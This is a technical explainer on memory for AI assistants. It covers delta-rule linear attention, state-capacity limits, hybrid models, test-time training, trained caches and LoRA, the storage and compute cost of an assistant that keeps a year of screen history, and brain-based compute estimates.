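Suppose the accounting agent has to remember how two branches write dates, with 1 for day first and −1 for month first. The key for Leeds is (1, 0) and the key for York is (0.8, 0.6). The keys are similar because both branches belong to the same company. The value is a single number, so S is a row of two numbers. After the layer stores Leeds with the value 1, S is (1, 0) and returns 1 for Leeds. Storing York adds −1 × (0.8, 0.6), so S becomes (0.2, −0.6). It now returns 0.2 for Leeds and −0.2 for York. Both signs are still right, but storing a few more branches could easily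 make them wrong.

DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, first reads what S already returns for the new key and stores only the difference:

S*ₜ* = S*ₜ*₋₁ + β*ₜ*(v*ₜ* − S*ₜ*₋₁k*ₜ*)k*ₜ*ᵀ

The model sets β, the strength of the update, between 0 and 1. With β = 1, S returns 0.8 for York where it should return −1, so the layer adds −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6). S becomes (−0.44, −1.08), which returns exactly −1 for York. It now returns −0.44 for Leeds, which has the wrong sign. The correction is more useful when a fact changes. If Leeds switches to month first, the plain rule adds −1 to the old 1 and returns 0, while DeltaNet replaces the old value and returns −1.

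The row (1, −3) would return the right answer for both branches, so the error in this example comes from the update rule, not from a lack of space. With keys of two numbers, S can store at most two unrelated values exactly, so space does run out with more branches. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) calls the resulting interference "memory collisions". The paper's design, Gated DeltaNet, also multiplies S by a factor α between 0 and 1 at each step, which lets the model clear old material quickly.

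The tests used models with 1.3 billion weights. When a number was hidden in 4,000 tokens of natural text, Gated DeltaNet found it 92.2% of the time and DeltaNet 18.6%. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's score fell to 29.6%. In an easier test with little else worth storing, DeltaNet scored 98.8% at 8,000 tokens and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%, probably because DeltaNet doesn't fade old entries. If α averages 0.999, a stored value shrinks to less than 1/20,000 of its original strength after 10,000 tokens. Keeping half of it over a million tokens would require an average α of about 0.9999993.

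### How much a fixed state can hold

No update rule can get around a simple limit. To recall any list of *N* arbitrary items of *b* bits each, a model needs a state of at least this size:

bits of state ≥ *N* × *b*

There are 2*ᴺᵇ* possible lists of *N* items with *b* bits each. If a model's state has fewer possible settings than this, at least two different lists leave it in the same setting, and the model can't tell them apart. For example, a thousand random ten-digit phone numbers need about 33 bits each, or 4 KB in total. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model whose state is 10 bits too small can copy at most one random list in 1,024 without a mistake.

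The bound applies to arbitrary items. Ordinary text needs fewer bits because it is partly predictable. A model also needs far less memory if the question comes before the text, although an assistant usually gets the question afterwards. On a lookup task where the question came first, Jelassi and colleagues found that fixed-state models did as well as the best transformer.

Real models need much more state than the minimum. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to memorise random pairs and found that each pair took 32 to 36 numbers of state. Copying random tokens took about 30 numbers per token. Each token carried 12 bits, so even at 16 bits per number the state was about 40 times the minimum.

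### Copying and recall experiments

In early comparisons, fixed-state models did much worse than transformers at copying and looking up text. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. They also gave existing models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat Mamba, a fixed-state model with 2.8 billion. Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so its good average score on that task did not reveal the weakness.

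Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, found that a larger state nearly always meant better recall within each design. They also trained three models of about 1.3 billion weights on the same 10 billion tokens. Their own design, Based, combines linear attention with a very short sliding window.

| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
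|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

Fixed-state models were about 25 times as fast and nearly as good on short questions, but much worse at using a document in their context.

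Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that much of this gap comes from training. A single DeltaNet layer, with a state the size of one layer in their language models, learned to recall 3,442 of 4,096 random pairs. But a full DeltaNet language model of about 340 million weights, trained in the usual way, hardly used this capacity. When a passage of 2,048 tokens was repeated, the model predicted 56% of the tokens in the copy, compared with 95.4% for a similar softmax model. It could guess about half of the copied tokens from the wording alone. In ordinary text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair from earlier in the context, so training seldom rewarded this kind of recall.

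Training on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy on unseen text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Another method repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps predict. Using it for the last fifth of training raised document-extraction scores by an average of 18.5 points across four linear designs, but slightly worsened general language modelling. One model trained this way throughout scored 48.9%, close to the softmax model's 52.1%.

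*Physics of Language Models* (2026), however, argues that linear layers learn recall so much more slowly than attention that even much longer training is unlikely to let them replace attention beyond a few thousand tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained their language models with a context of 4,096 tokens, so their results don't settle what would happen at a million.

### Hybrid models

Many recent open models are hybrids, in which most layers have a recurrent state and a few have a full KV cache. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer in Qwen3.5 4B and nine in Granite-4.0-H 1B.

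The softmax and linear layers seem to play different roles in retrieval. According to *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), long-distance recall depends disproportionately on the few softmax layers. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers build the query that the softmax layers use to search the context, so removing the wrong linear layer could also break retrieval.

Hybrids don't appear to lose general ability. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares three models with 25 billion weights each, trained on the same amount of text. A hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, a hybrid with sliding windows 51.2% and a model with only full attention 49.9%. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding with fairly short inputs, so they don't measure long-range recall. The Qwen Team keeps full attention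 in every fourth layer and considers it particularly important for long contexts.

Qwen3.8 27B shows how much memory this saves. Qwen lists 64 layers, of which 48 use Gated DeltaNet and 16 use full attention. Each full-attention layer has four key-value heads of 256 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the KV cache takes:

2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 48 heads with a 128 × 128 matrix each, so the recurrent state is:

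48 × 48 × 128 × 128 ≈ 37.7 million numbers

That is 75 MB at 2 bytes per number or 151 MB at 4 bytes, whatever the length of the context. The table assumes 4 bytes.

| Context | KV cache | Recurrent state | KV cache if all 64 layers had full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.07 GB | 0.15 GB | 0.26 GB |
| 262,144 tokens (standard limit) | 17.2 GB | 0.15 GB | 68.7 GB |
| 1 million tokens (extended limit) | 65.5 GB | 0.15 GB | 262 GB |

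The hybrid design cuts the cache to a quarter, but the cache still grows with every token. At a million tokens, it takes more memory than the model's 54 GB of weights, while the recurrent layers, which make up three quarters of the model's layers, account for only about 0.2% of the context memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no recurrent layers, yet its cache needs only 0.89 GB at this length, so compressing the attention cache can save far more memory than replacing three quarters of it with recurrent layers.

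Lindqvist and Orvieto's ratio implies that one of Qwen's recurrent layers could recall about 22,000 arbitrary pairs if it were trained only for that. That is plenty for a chapter but few compared with a million tokens. A larger state would help, and it can be a better use of memory than a larger cache. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) compared two hybrids, one with four times the usual recurrent state and the other with twice the usual KV cache. The hybrid with the larger state made better predictions at every length. The one with the larger cache was only slightly better at recall and used almost twice as much memory at 64,000 tokens.

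### Training a memory while the model reads

Yang and colleagues point out that DeltaNet's update is one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The step reduces the squared error between the value that S returns for a key and the correct value:

loss = ½‖Sk − v‖²

S is therefore a very small network that the layer trains as it reads. Test-time training applies the same idea to larger networks, which can store more complicated patterns than a single matrix.

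*Titans* (2025) describes a multi-layer memory network that stores information in its weights. The network still learns to predict each value from its key, and surprising tokens change the weights more. *Titans* reports contexts of more than 2 million tokens. *Nested Learning* (2025) builds on this with an architecture called Hope, whose memories update at different rates, and reports better continual learning. Each user needs a separate copy of every memory that changes, and the server has to do extra computation to train these memories on the input.

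These designs are hard to add to existing models. *Select-TTT* (2026) notes that they often require expensive training from scratch, and that updating after every token prevents chips from working in parallel. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the Titans design and found that updating the memory with the rest of the model frozen was not enough for meaningful learning.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the keys and values from the objective. Its method, TTT-E2E, trains the model on the context by next-token prediction, as in ordinary training. The model reads 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted each one, adjusts some of its weights and goes on to the next 1,000. The updates change only the MLPs (layers that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. A sliding window of 8,000 tokens covers recent text.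 The original training simulates these updates to find starting weights that will predict well after them.

With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention and processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. Part of the advantage in prediction appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so that part can't come from memory. TTT-E2E recalled exact details very poorly. It found a passkey hidden in the text 46% of the time at 16,000 tokens, 24% at 32,000, 13% at 64,000 and 6% at 128,000, while full attention found it 99% of the time at 128,000. TTT-E2E's scores almost exactly match the share of the text that fits in its sliding window, so the updated weights apparently retained nothing of the passkey.

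A memory like this might absorb a client's style or the general workings of a codebase, but an assistant would still need search to find a date or an account number. In the version with 760 million weights, the changing layers hold 88 million numbers, or 176 MB per user at 2 bytes each. If the share stayed the same in a model with 27 billion weights, each user would need about 6 GB, as much as Qwen3.8 27B's KV cache for 95,000 tokens. A backward pass is usually assumed to take twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so updating the last quarter of the network would increase the arithmetic needed for reading by as much as half. The original training also takes 3.4 times as long as normal at a context of 8,000 tokens.

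Test-time training can also work on released models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) updates a small set of weights towards the model's internal representation of the next token. On LongBench-v2, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B's by 3.7, without harming general knowledge.

None of these studies reports updating weights during use in a model with hundreds of billions of them. The delta rule is used at that scale, but only in the recurrent layers of hybrid models. The Qwen3.5 series uses Gated DeltaNet, according to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), and its flagship has 397 billion weights.

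### Trained caches

A server can also do the training in advance. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model and trains a small KV cache to stand in for a large set of documents. Training the cache only to predict the documents let the model recite them but not answer other questions about them. So the researchers have the model write conversations about short excerpts, then adjust the cache until the model, using the cache instead of the excerpt, gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as it would with the excerpt in its context.

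With models of 3 and 8 billion weights, the trained caches matched the quality of putting the text in the context on documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, and used 38.6 times less memory on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, 100,000 tokens normally take 13 GB, so a trained cache would take about 0.34 GB at that ratio. The method also worked on a 484,000-token textbook, almost four times the length of the model's context window. Two caches trained separately also worked together, which suggests that an assistant could train a new one every month instead of retraining from scratch.

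Training a cache for the 8-billion-weight model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips. By the prefill formula, a single H100 could process 100,000 tokens in about 6 seconds, so training the cache takes more than 2,000 times as much chip time. That can be worthwhile for a legal archive that a whole firm consults. For personal memory it looks excessive, since retraining once a day for a million users would occupy about 167,000 H100s around the clock. Eyuboglu and colleagues had not optimised their code, so the training time could fall a lot.

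### Small additions to the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to train a model cheaply for one task or customer. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains 26 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 164,000, or 0.6% as many. Developers can train A and B on any objective, such as predicting a user's documents or imitating the answers the model gives when those documents are in its context.

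Eyuboglu and colleagues compared LoRA with a trained cache. When both took up about 0.6 GB, the cache scored 4.5 points higher at translating from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook. LoRA also damaged unrelated knowledge. As its size grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a trained cache of similar size, the score fell only to 54.3%.

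Both kinds of memory, like an ordinary saved cache, work only with the model they were made for, so the provider must retrain every user's memory for each new model.

### Forgetting

The drop in LoRA's MMLU score is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. The same thing happened on a small scale when storing York changed the answer for Leeds. In a large network, each weight affects many answers, so training on one user's accounts can change the model's answers about chemistry. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity must lose some old information to store new information.

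Researchers disagree about how much LoRA training makes models forget. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites several studies in which LoRA forgot little even after substantial training, while *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites others that found forgetting. Some of the measurements may be faulty. Studies that merge several LoRA additions into one model regularly report losses of more than 20 points, but *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found defective additions in public collections, and the loss from merging one of those can look just like forgetting.

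One remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes old training material with the new. Another is to penalise the model for departing from its earlier answers. TTT-E2E gives each block it updates a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. With LoRA, the provider can remove the added weights and get the original model back.

These safeguards mostly protect general knowledge. An assistant also has to keep what it learned about its user in June while it learns new things in December. Tandon and colleagues tested at most 128,000 tokens, and Eyuboglu and colleagues trained each cache on a fixed set of documents, so we can infer little from their experiments about how a memory would survive months of updates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes proposals for a periodic "sleep" phase, in which the model transfers recent experience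 into its long-term weights. Such a phase could include rehearsal, but it would increase the computation needed for every user.

### Why personal weights make serving more expensive

Batching saves time because users share one copy of the weights, but personal weights, like personal caches, need a separate read for each user:

bytes per step = shared weights + users × (personal weights + personal cache)

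The table applies this to 32 users of an 8-billion-weight model on a chip that reads 3 TB per second. It leaves out the caches of their current conversations.

| What each user has | Size per user | Read per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of their own | 0 | 16 GB | 5 ms |
| Trained cache for 100,000 tokens | 0.34 GB | 27 GB | 9 ms |
| Large LoRA addition | 1 GB | 48 GB | 16 ms |
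| Own copy of 12% of the weights, as in TTT-E2E | 1.9 GB | 73 GB | 24 ms |
| Own copy of the whole model | 16 GB | 512 GB | 171 ms |

If each user has their own full model, serving 32 people takes 32 times as long as serving one, so batching saves no time. The weights would also fill at least seven 80 GB chips. Small per-user additions to a shared model keep most of the benefit of batching. However, Eyuboglu and colleagues note that LoRA needs special software to serve many users efficiently, while existing servers can load a trained cache like any other saved cache.

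Personal weights take up HBM only while their user is active. When the user returns, loading 1 GB of them from the flash card in the earlier comparison would take about a quarter of a second.

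## A worked estimate for an assistant with a year of memory

Suppose an assistant watches its user's computer screen all year and keeps everything it sees in its context window. To estimate how much context this takes, Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots per second, or 500 tokens per second. At that rate, 1 million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work, 10 million hold almost six hours and 10 billion hold about eight months.

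The eight months assume that the work never stops. Someone who works eight hours a day for 250 days a year is at the computer for 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds:

7.2 million seconds × 500 tokens per second = 3.6 billion tokens

Ten billion tokens would therefore hold almost three working years.

Epoch AI's estimate for text is much lower. It is based on a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day (about three research papers) and thinks in words for six hours at 125 words per minute, which adds 60,000 tokens. Rounding up to 100,000 tokens a day gives 36 million for a 360-day year, a hundredth of the visual record. For 250 working days, the total would be 25 million.

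An assistant can't record its user's thoughts, so the nearest equivalent is its own reasoning, which can be much longer. A model running at 103 tokens per second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.2, would write about 740 million tokens if it reasoned for all 2,000 hours. The figure of 36 million applies to an assistant that thinks about as much as a person does.

### How many tokens a screen needs

Epoch AI acknowledges that screens full of text may need more than 250 tokens each. A token in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash covers 42 × 42 pixels, so 250 tokens cover an image of about 885 × 498 pixels. That is less than half the width and height of a full HD screen, so small print would be hard to read. For operating a computer, Google recommends 2,240 tokens per image, about nine times as many.

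A specialised encoder can represent video in far fewer tokens. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model that learns to use a computer from screen recordings. It fits an average of 1 hour 40 minutes of video at 30 frames per second into a million tokens, or 167 tokens per second. That is a third of Epoch AI's token rate at 15 times the frame rate. The company estimates that an ordinary vision-language model would use a million tokens on one minute of the same video.

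Screen recordings compress well because a cursor crossing an empty page contains little information, although scrolling through dense text contains a lot. Standard Intelligence reports that its encoder can still read text. But FDM-1 predicts key presses and mouse movements and doesn't reason in words, so its success doesn't show that a language model could answer detailed questions from such compact tokens.

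Photon-1, a similar model from Induction Labs, takes one frame per second and turns each into 960 tokens, according to gmagazine. Epoch AI's rate of 500 tokens per second falls between the rates of these two systems. It looks reasonable for a model built for screens, but low for a general model that has to read small text.

### Storage for one working year

The table applies three cache sizes from earlier: 328 KB per token for Llama 2 70B, 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3 and 890 bytes for V4.1-Flash. V4.1-Flash accepts at most a million tokens, or about half an hour of Epoch AI's visual record, and every row exceeds that limit. The figures measure only how much space the caches would take, not whether any of these models could use them. The rows for FDM-1 and Photon-1 also assume that a language model could work with tokens at their rates.

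| What the assistant keeps | Tokens per year | At 328 KB | At 70 KB | At 890 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and inner speech as text | 36 million | 12 TB | 2.5 TB | 32 GB |
| One 250-token screenshot every 10 seconds | 180 million | 59 TB | 13 TB | 160 GB |
| Two per second for the latest 25 days, one every 10 seconds before that | 522 million | 171 TB | 37 TB | 465 GB |
| 30 frames per second at FDM-1's rate | 1.2 billion | 393 TB | 84 TB | 1.1 TB |
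| Two 250-token screenshots per second | 3.6 billion | 1.2 PB | 250 TB | 3.2 TB |
| One frame per second at Photon-1's rate | 6.9 billion | 2.3 PB | 486 TB | 6.2 TB |
| Two 2,240-token screenshots per second | 32 billion | 10.6 PB | 2.3 PB | 29 TB |

(1 PB is 1,000 TB.)

The estimate depends most on what the assistant records, since the largest row has about 900 times as many tokens as the smallest. Cache design changes the result by a factor of 368. Working hours matter much less, because recording around the clock would multiply the visual record by only 4.4.

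Keeping less detail from older days reduces the visual record to a seventh of its size, but the assistant then loses most things that were on the screen for only a few seconds. Epoch AI suggests sleep-time compute, in which the model connects and condenses what it has recently seen while it is idle. This should preserve more of what matters than a fixed rule would, though the model still has to predict what its user will ask about later.

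The 3.2 TB version fits on a single flash card. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists basic object storage at $0.0147 per GiB per month (a GiB is 1.07 GB). At that price, storing the full visual record would cost about $44 a month with V4.1-Flash's cache, $3,500 with DeepSeek-V3's and $16,000 with Llama 2 70B's. The text record would cost about 44 cents a month with V4.1-Flash's.

Renting a cache from a model provider can cost far more. Google charges $0.50 per hour to keep a million tokens cached for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the price doubles in January 2027. At the current rate, the text record would cost $18 an hour and the visual record $1,800. Presumably the price covers keeping the cache ready for immediate use, which an assistant doesn't need for most of its old memories.

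The assistant could also save the recording instead of the cache. Photon-1's tokens for a frame take about 2.2 KB before a language model processes them, so a working year would take 16 GB. To look back at an event, the assistant would load that part of the recording and process it again. At DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.15 per million tokens, rereading half an hour of screenshots costs 15 cents, so saving the cache saves money only if the assistant looks back at more than about 290 half-hour periods a month. Loading the saved cache would still be much faster than reprocessing the recording.

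### Magic's 638 chips, two years later

Estimates of this kind have changed enormously since August 2024. Magic's figure of 638 H100 chips for one user of Llama 3.1 405B comes from this sum in *100M Token Context Windows*:

126 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 2 × 100 million ≈ 51 TB

At 80 GB per chip, that is 638 H100s. With V4.1-Flash's cache, the same number of tokens takes 89 GB, slightly more than one H100 can hold and less than half the memory of one B200. Almost all of this reduction in chips comes from the model's design, because a B200 has only 2.4 times as much memory as an H100.

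At Nebius' on-demand price of $4.50 an hour each, 638 H100s would cost about $2,900 an hour. The share of a B200 that V4.1-Flash needs for the cache would cost about $4 an hour.

Magic also said that its own model, LTM-2-mini, could use a context of 100 million tokens with a thousandth of the arithmetic of Llama's attention. V4.1-Flash would come fairly close, with about a 400th. By the formulas used earlier, its search needs about 2 trillion FLOP for each output token at that length, compared with about 830 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B's attention.

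A hundred million tokens would hold almost three years of text at Epoch AI's daily rate, but only seven working days of screenshots.

### Finding one moment in a year

With 3.2 TB of cache, reading everything for each output token would take 0.4 seconds at one B200's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. One B200 can't hold that much, but 17 can, and they could read it in parallel in 24 ms. Keeping one person's memory ready this way would cost about $145 an hour at Nebius' prices, so the model has to select what it reads.

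In the design that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes, four layers still scan the whole context to make this selection, which would be slow at this length. Their search keys take 170 bytes per token of context, or 612 GB for the visual record. Four B200s could hold these keys, but scanning them at the bandwidth of one chip would take 77 ms per output token. For the text record, the keys take only 6 GB and the scan takes less than a millisecond.

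A coarser first search of the visual record, using one averaged key for every 32 tokens (the block size KVMem uses), would reduce the data to about 19 GB and the scan to 2.4 ms. As with HiSA, averaging could hide the relevant moment, such as an error message that appeared for half a second in March and takes up part of one screenshot among 14.4 million.

### The cost of watching

At 2 FLOP for each of V4.1-Flash's 8 billion active parameters in prefill, running the language model on the screenshots takes:

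500 tokens per second × 2 × 8 billion = 8 trillion FLOP/s

Encoding the images adds about 5 trillion. Photon-1's training run performed 4.4 × 10²² FLOP in about 30,000 hours of H200 time, so a realistic sustained rate is roughly 410 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, watching one screen would take about 3% of an H200, not counting the compute the attention layers need to search the history.

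The search soon dominates. For each new token, three encoder layers compare 32 queries of 128 numbers with one search key for every two earlier tokens. With *N* tokens of history, that comes to:

3 × *N*/2 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 12,288 × *N* FLOP

After 43 minutes of recording, the search takes more than the 16 billion FLOP that the weights require. By the end of the year, it would need 22 quadrillion FLOP/s. The total over the year is about 8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice what it took to train Photon-1, though V4.1-Flash can do these comparisons in less demanding 4-bit arithmetic.

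The assistant can avoid most of this work by searching only the last million tokens while it watches, and searching the full year only when it has a question to answer. But it might then miss connections as they happen. For example, it could watch its user repeat a mistake from March without recognizing the repetition.

The table uses Nebius' on-demand prices and V4.1-Flash's design. It assumes that many users share the chips, which run the full search at 70% of their top 4-bit speed.

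| Cost over one year | Screenshots | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Processing new input, without search | $340 | $2 |
| Searching the whole history for every new token | $27,000 | $3 |
| Keeping a full year's cache in object storage | $530 | $5 |
| Keeping that cache in HBM for 2,000 hours | $289,000 | $2,800 |

With limited search and cheap storage, a year of watching the screen would cost roughly $900, excluding the assistant's replies and lookups. An assistant with its own server would cost far more, because V4.1-Flash's main weights would fill at least two B200s even at 4.5 bits per weight, and renting two for 2,000 hours costs $34,000.

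Chip rental prices also vary between sources and from week to week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied market price on November 28 at $9.52 an hour for a B200, compared with Nebius' $8.50, and $2.95 for an H100, compared with Nebius' $4.50. The H200 rose 14.7% that week to $6.88. At that price, the processing cost would be about $440 instead of $340.

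DeepSeek's own prices suggest a similar cost for processing. *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* (deepakness) lists fresh input to V4.1-Flash at $0.15 per million tokens off-peak and twice that at peak times. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists the same prices in October. If image tokens cost the same as text, 3.6 billion of them would cost $540 to $1,080.

The customer also pays for the cached context with every request. A million cached tokens cost $0.003 off-peak, but an assistant that sent a request every second with an almost full context window would make 7.2 million requests a year, costing about $21,600. Sending the screenshots in groups every 10 seconds would cut this to $2,160, but the assistant would notice things up to 10 seconds late.

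Each time the developer replaces the model, the new one would have to reprocess the old recording, at about the same cost as the first time. This work isn't urgent, so it could run on chips that the provider may reclaim at short notice. Nebius rents H200s on those terms from $0.79 an hour, which would cut the cost of reprocessing a year of screenshots to about $50.

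## Estimates drawn from the human brain

A human brain remembers decades of experience, perceives continuously and responds within a fraction of a second, using about 20 watts. Estimates of its computing power can therefore be used to guess how much hardware these abilities need, without starting from any existing model.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any cognitive task a brain can do, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to predict when AI would match people.

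Carlsmith compares estimating hardware needs from the human brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When one fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The basic sum is:

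FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire around 100 times per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes take energy. According to a 2003 analysis that Carlsmith cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

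The low figure of one FLOP is based on treating a spike as a single addition that changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. The high figure allows for complications, such as the way this effect rises and fades over about 20 ms, which one researcher estimates would take 40 FLOP to compute.

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. Simple models take about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and a classic detailed model takes about a million, so 100 billion neurons again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits into the same range, but considers it one of the largest uncertainties. He expects other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, to add little because most are slower or less precisely targeted.

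The total could be much too low. It counts arithmetic only when a spike arrives, and a simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models of them. Researchers in a 2020 study used a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. That network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though the researchers thought a smaller network would probably have worked.

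The same method could also give an estimate that is much too high, as it would for a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors that switch up to a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Brains may similarly use many unreliable neurons to represent a quantity that a computer could store as a single number.

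Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more persuasive. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ below 10%. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so by this estimate a single chip from 2022 probably has enough arithmetic speed. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so his estimate does not show whether the chip has enough of either.

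### Checks from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the results of the other three methods, which he trusts less.

The functional method estimates the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, chosen because a computer can already do that job, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it mainly detects edges and motion. The rest of the brain is 1,000 to a million times as large, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, synapses, weight or energy, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

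The same method can start from image recognition. An efficient network needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures per second that a person can recognise. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that this work occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

10¹⁰ × 100 / (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

He calls these two assumptions "very made-up", and varying them gives anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

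The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. On 20 watts, an ideal computer could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if each erased as many bits as current multiplier circuits do. These figures aren't strict upper limits on what a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP and some computations can avoid erasing bits.

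The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* treats each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network. Supercomputers that match the brain's steps per second perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two results differ by a factor of at least 90, so the method can't narrow the range much.

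### Copying a brain in detail

Much higher figures come from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough for the copy to behave like the original. The computing power required depends on the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for simulating only averages over groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants in a workshop mostly expected the necessary detail to lie between individual spikes, at 10¹⁸, and the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵. The 10¹⁸ figure may be too low, as Carlsmith points out that the method used for the other levels would give a higher one.

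The table converts these estimates into Nvidia Rubin chips at their full 16-bit speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ignoring memory.

| Basis of estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin chips for the highest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 25 | Carlsmith |
| Image recognition, scaled up | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | 75 | Carlsmith |
| Retina, scaled up | 10¹²–10²⁰ | 25,000 | Carlsmith |
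| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ | 75 | AI Impacts |
| Energy limit | 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ | 1.8 million | Carlsmith |
| Emulation of spikes | 10¹⁸ | 250 | AI Impacts |
| Emulation of electrical activity within cells | 10²² | 2.5 million | AI Impacts |
| Emulation of cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2.5 billion | AI Impacts |

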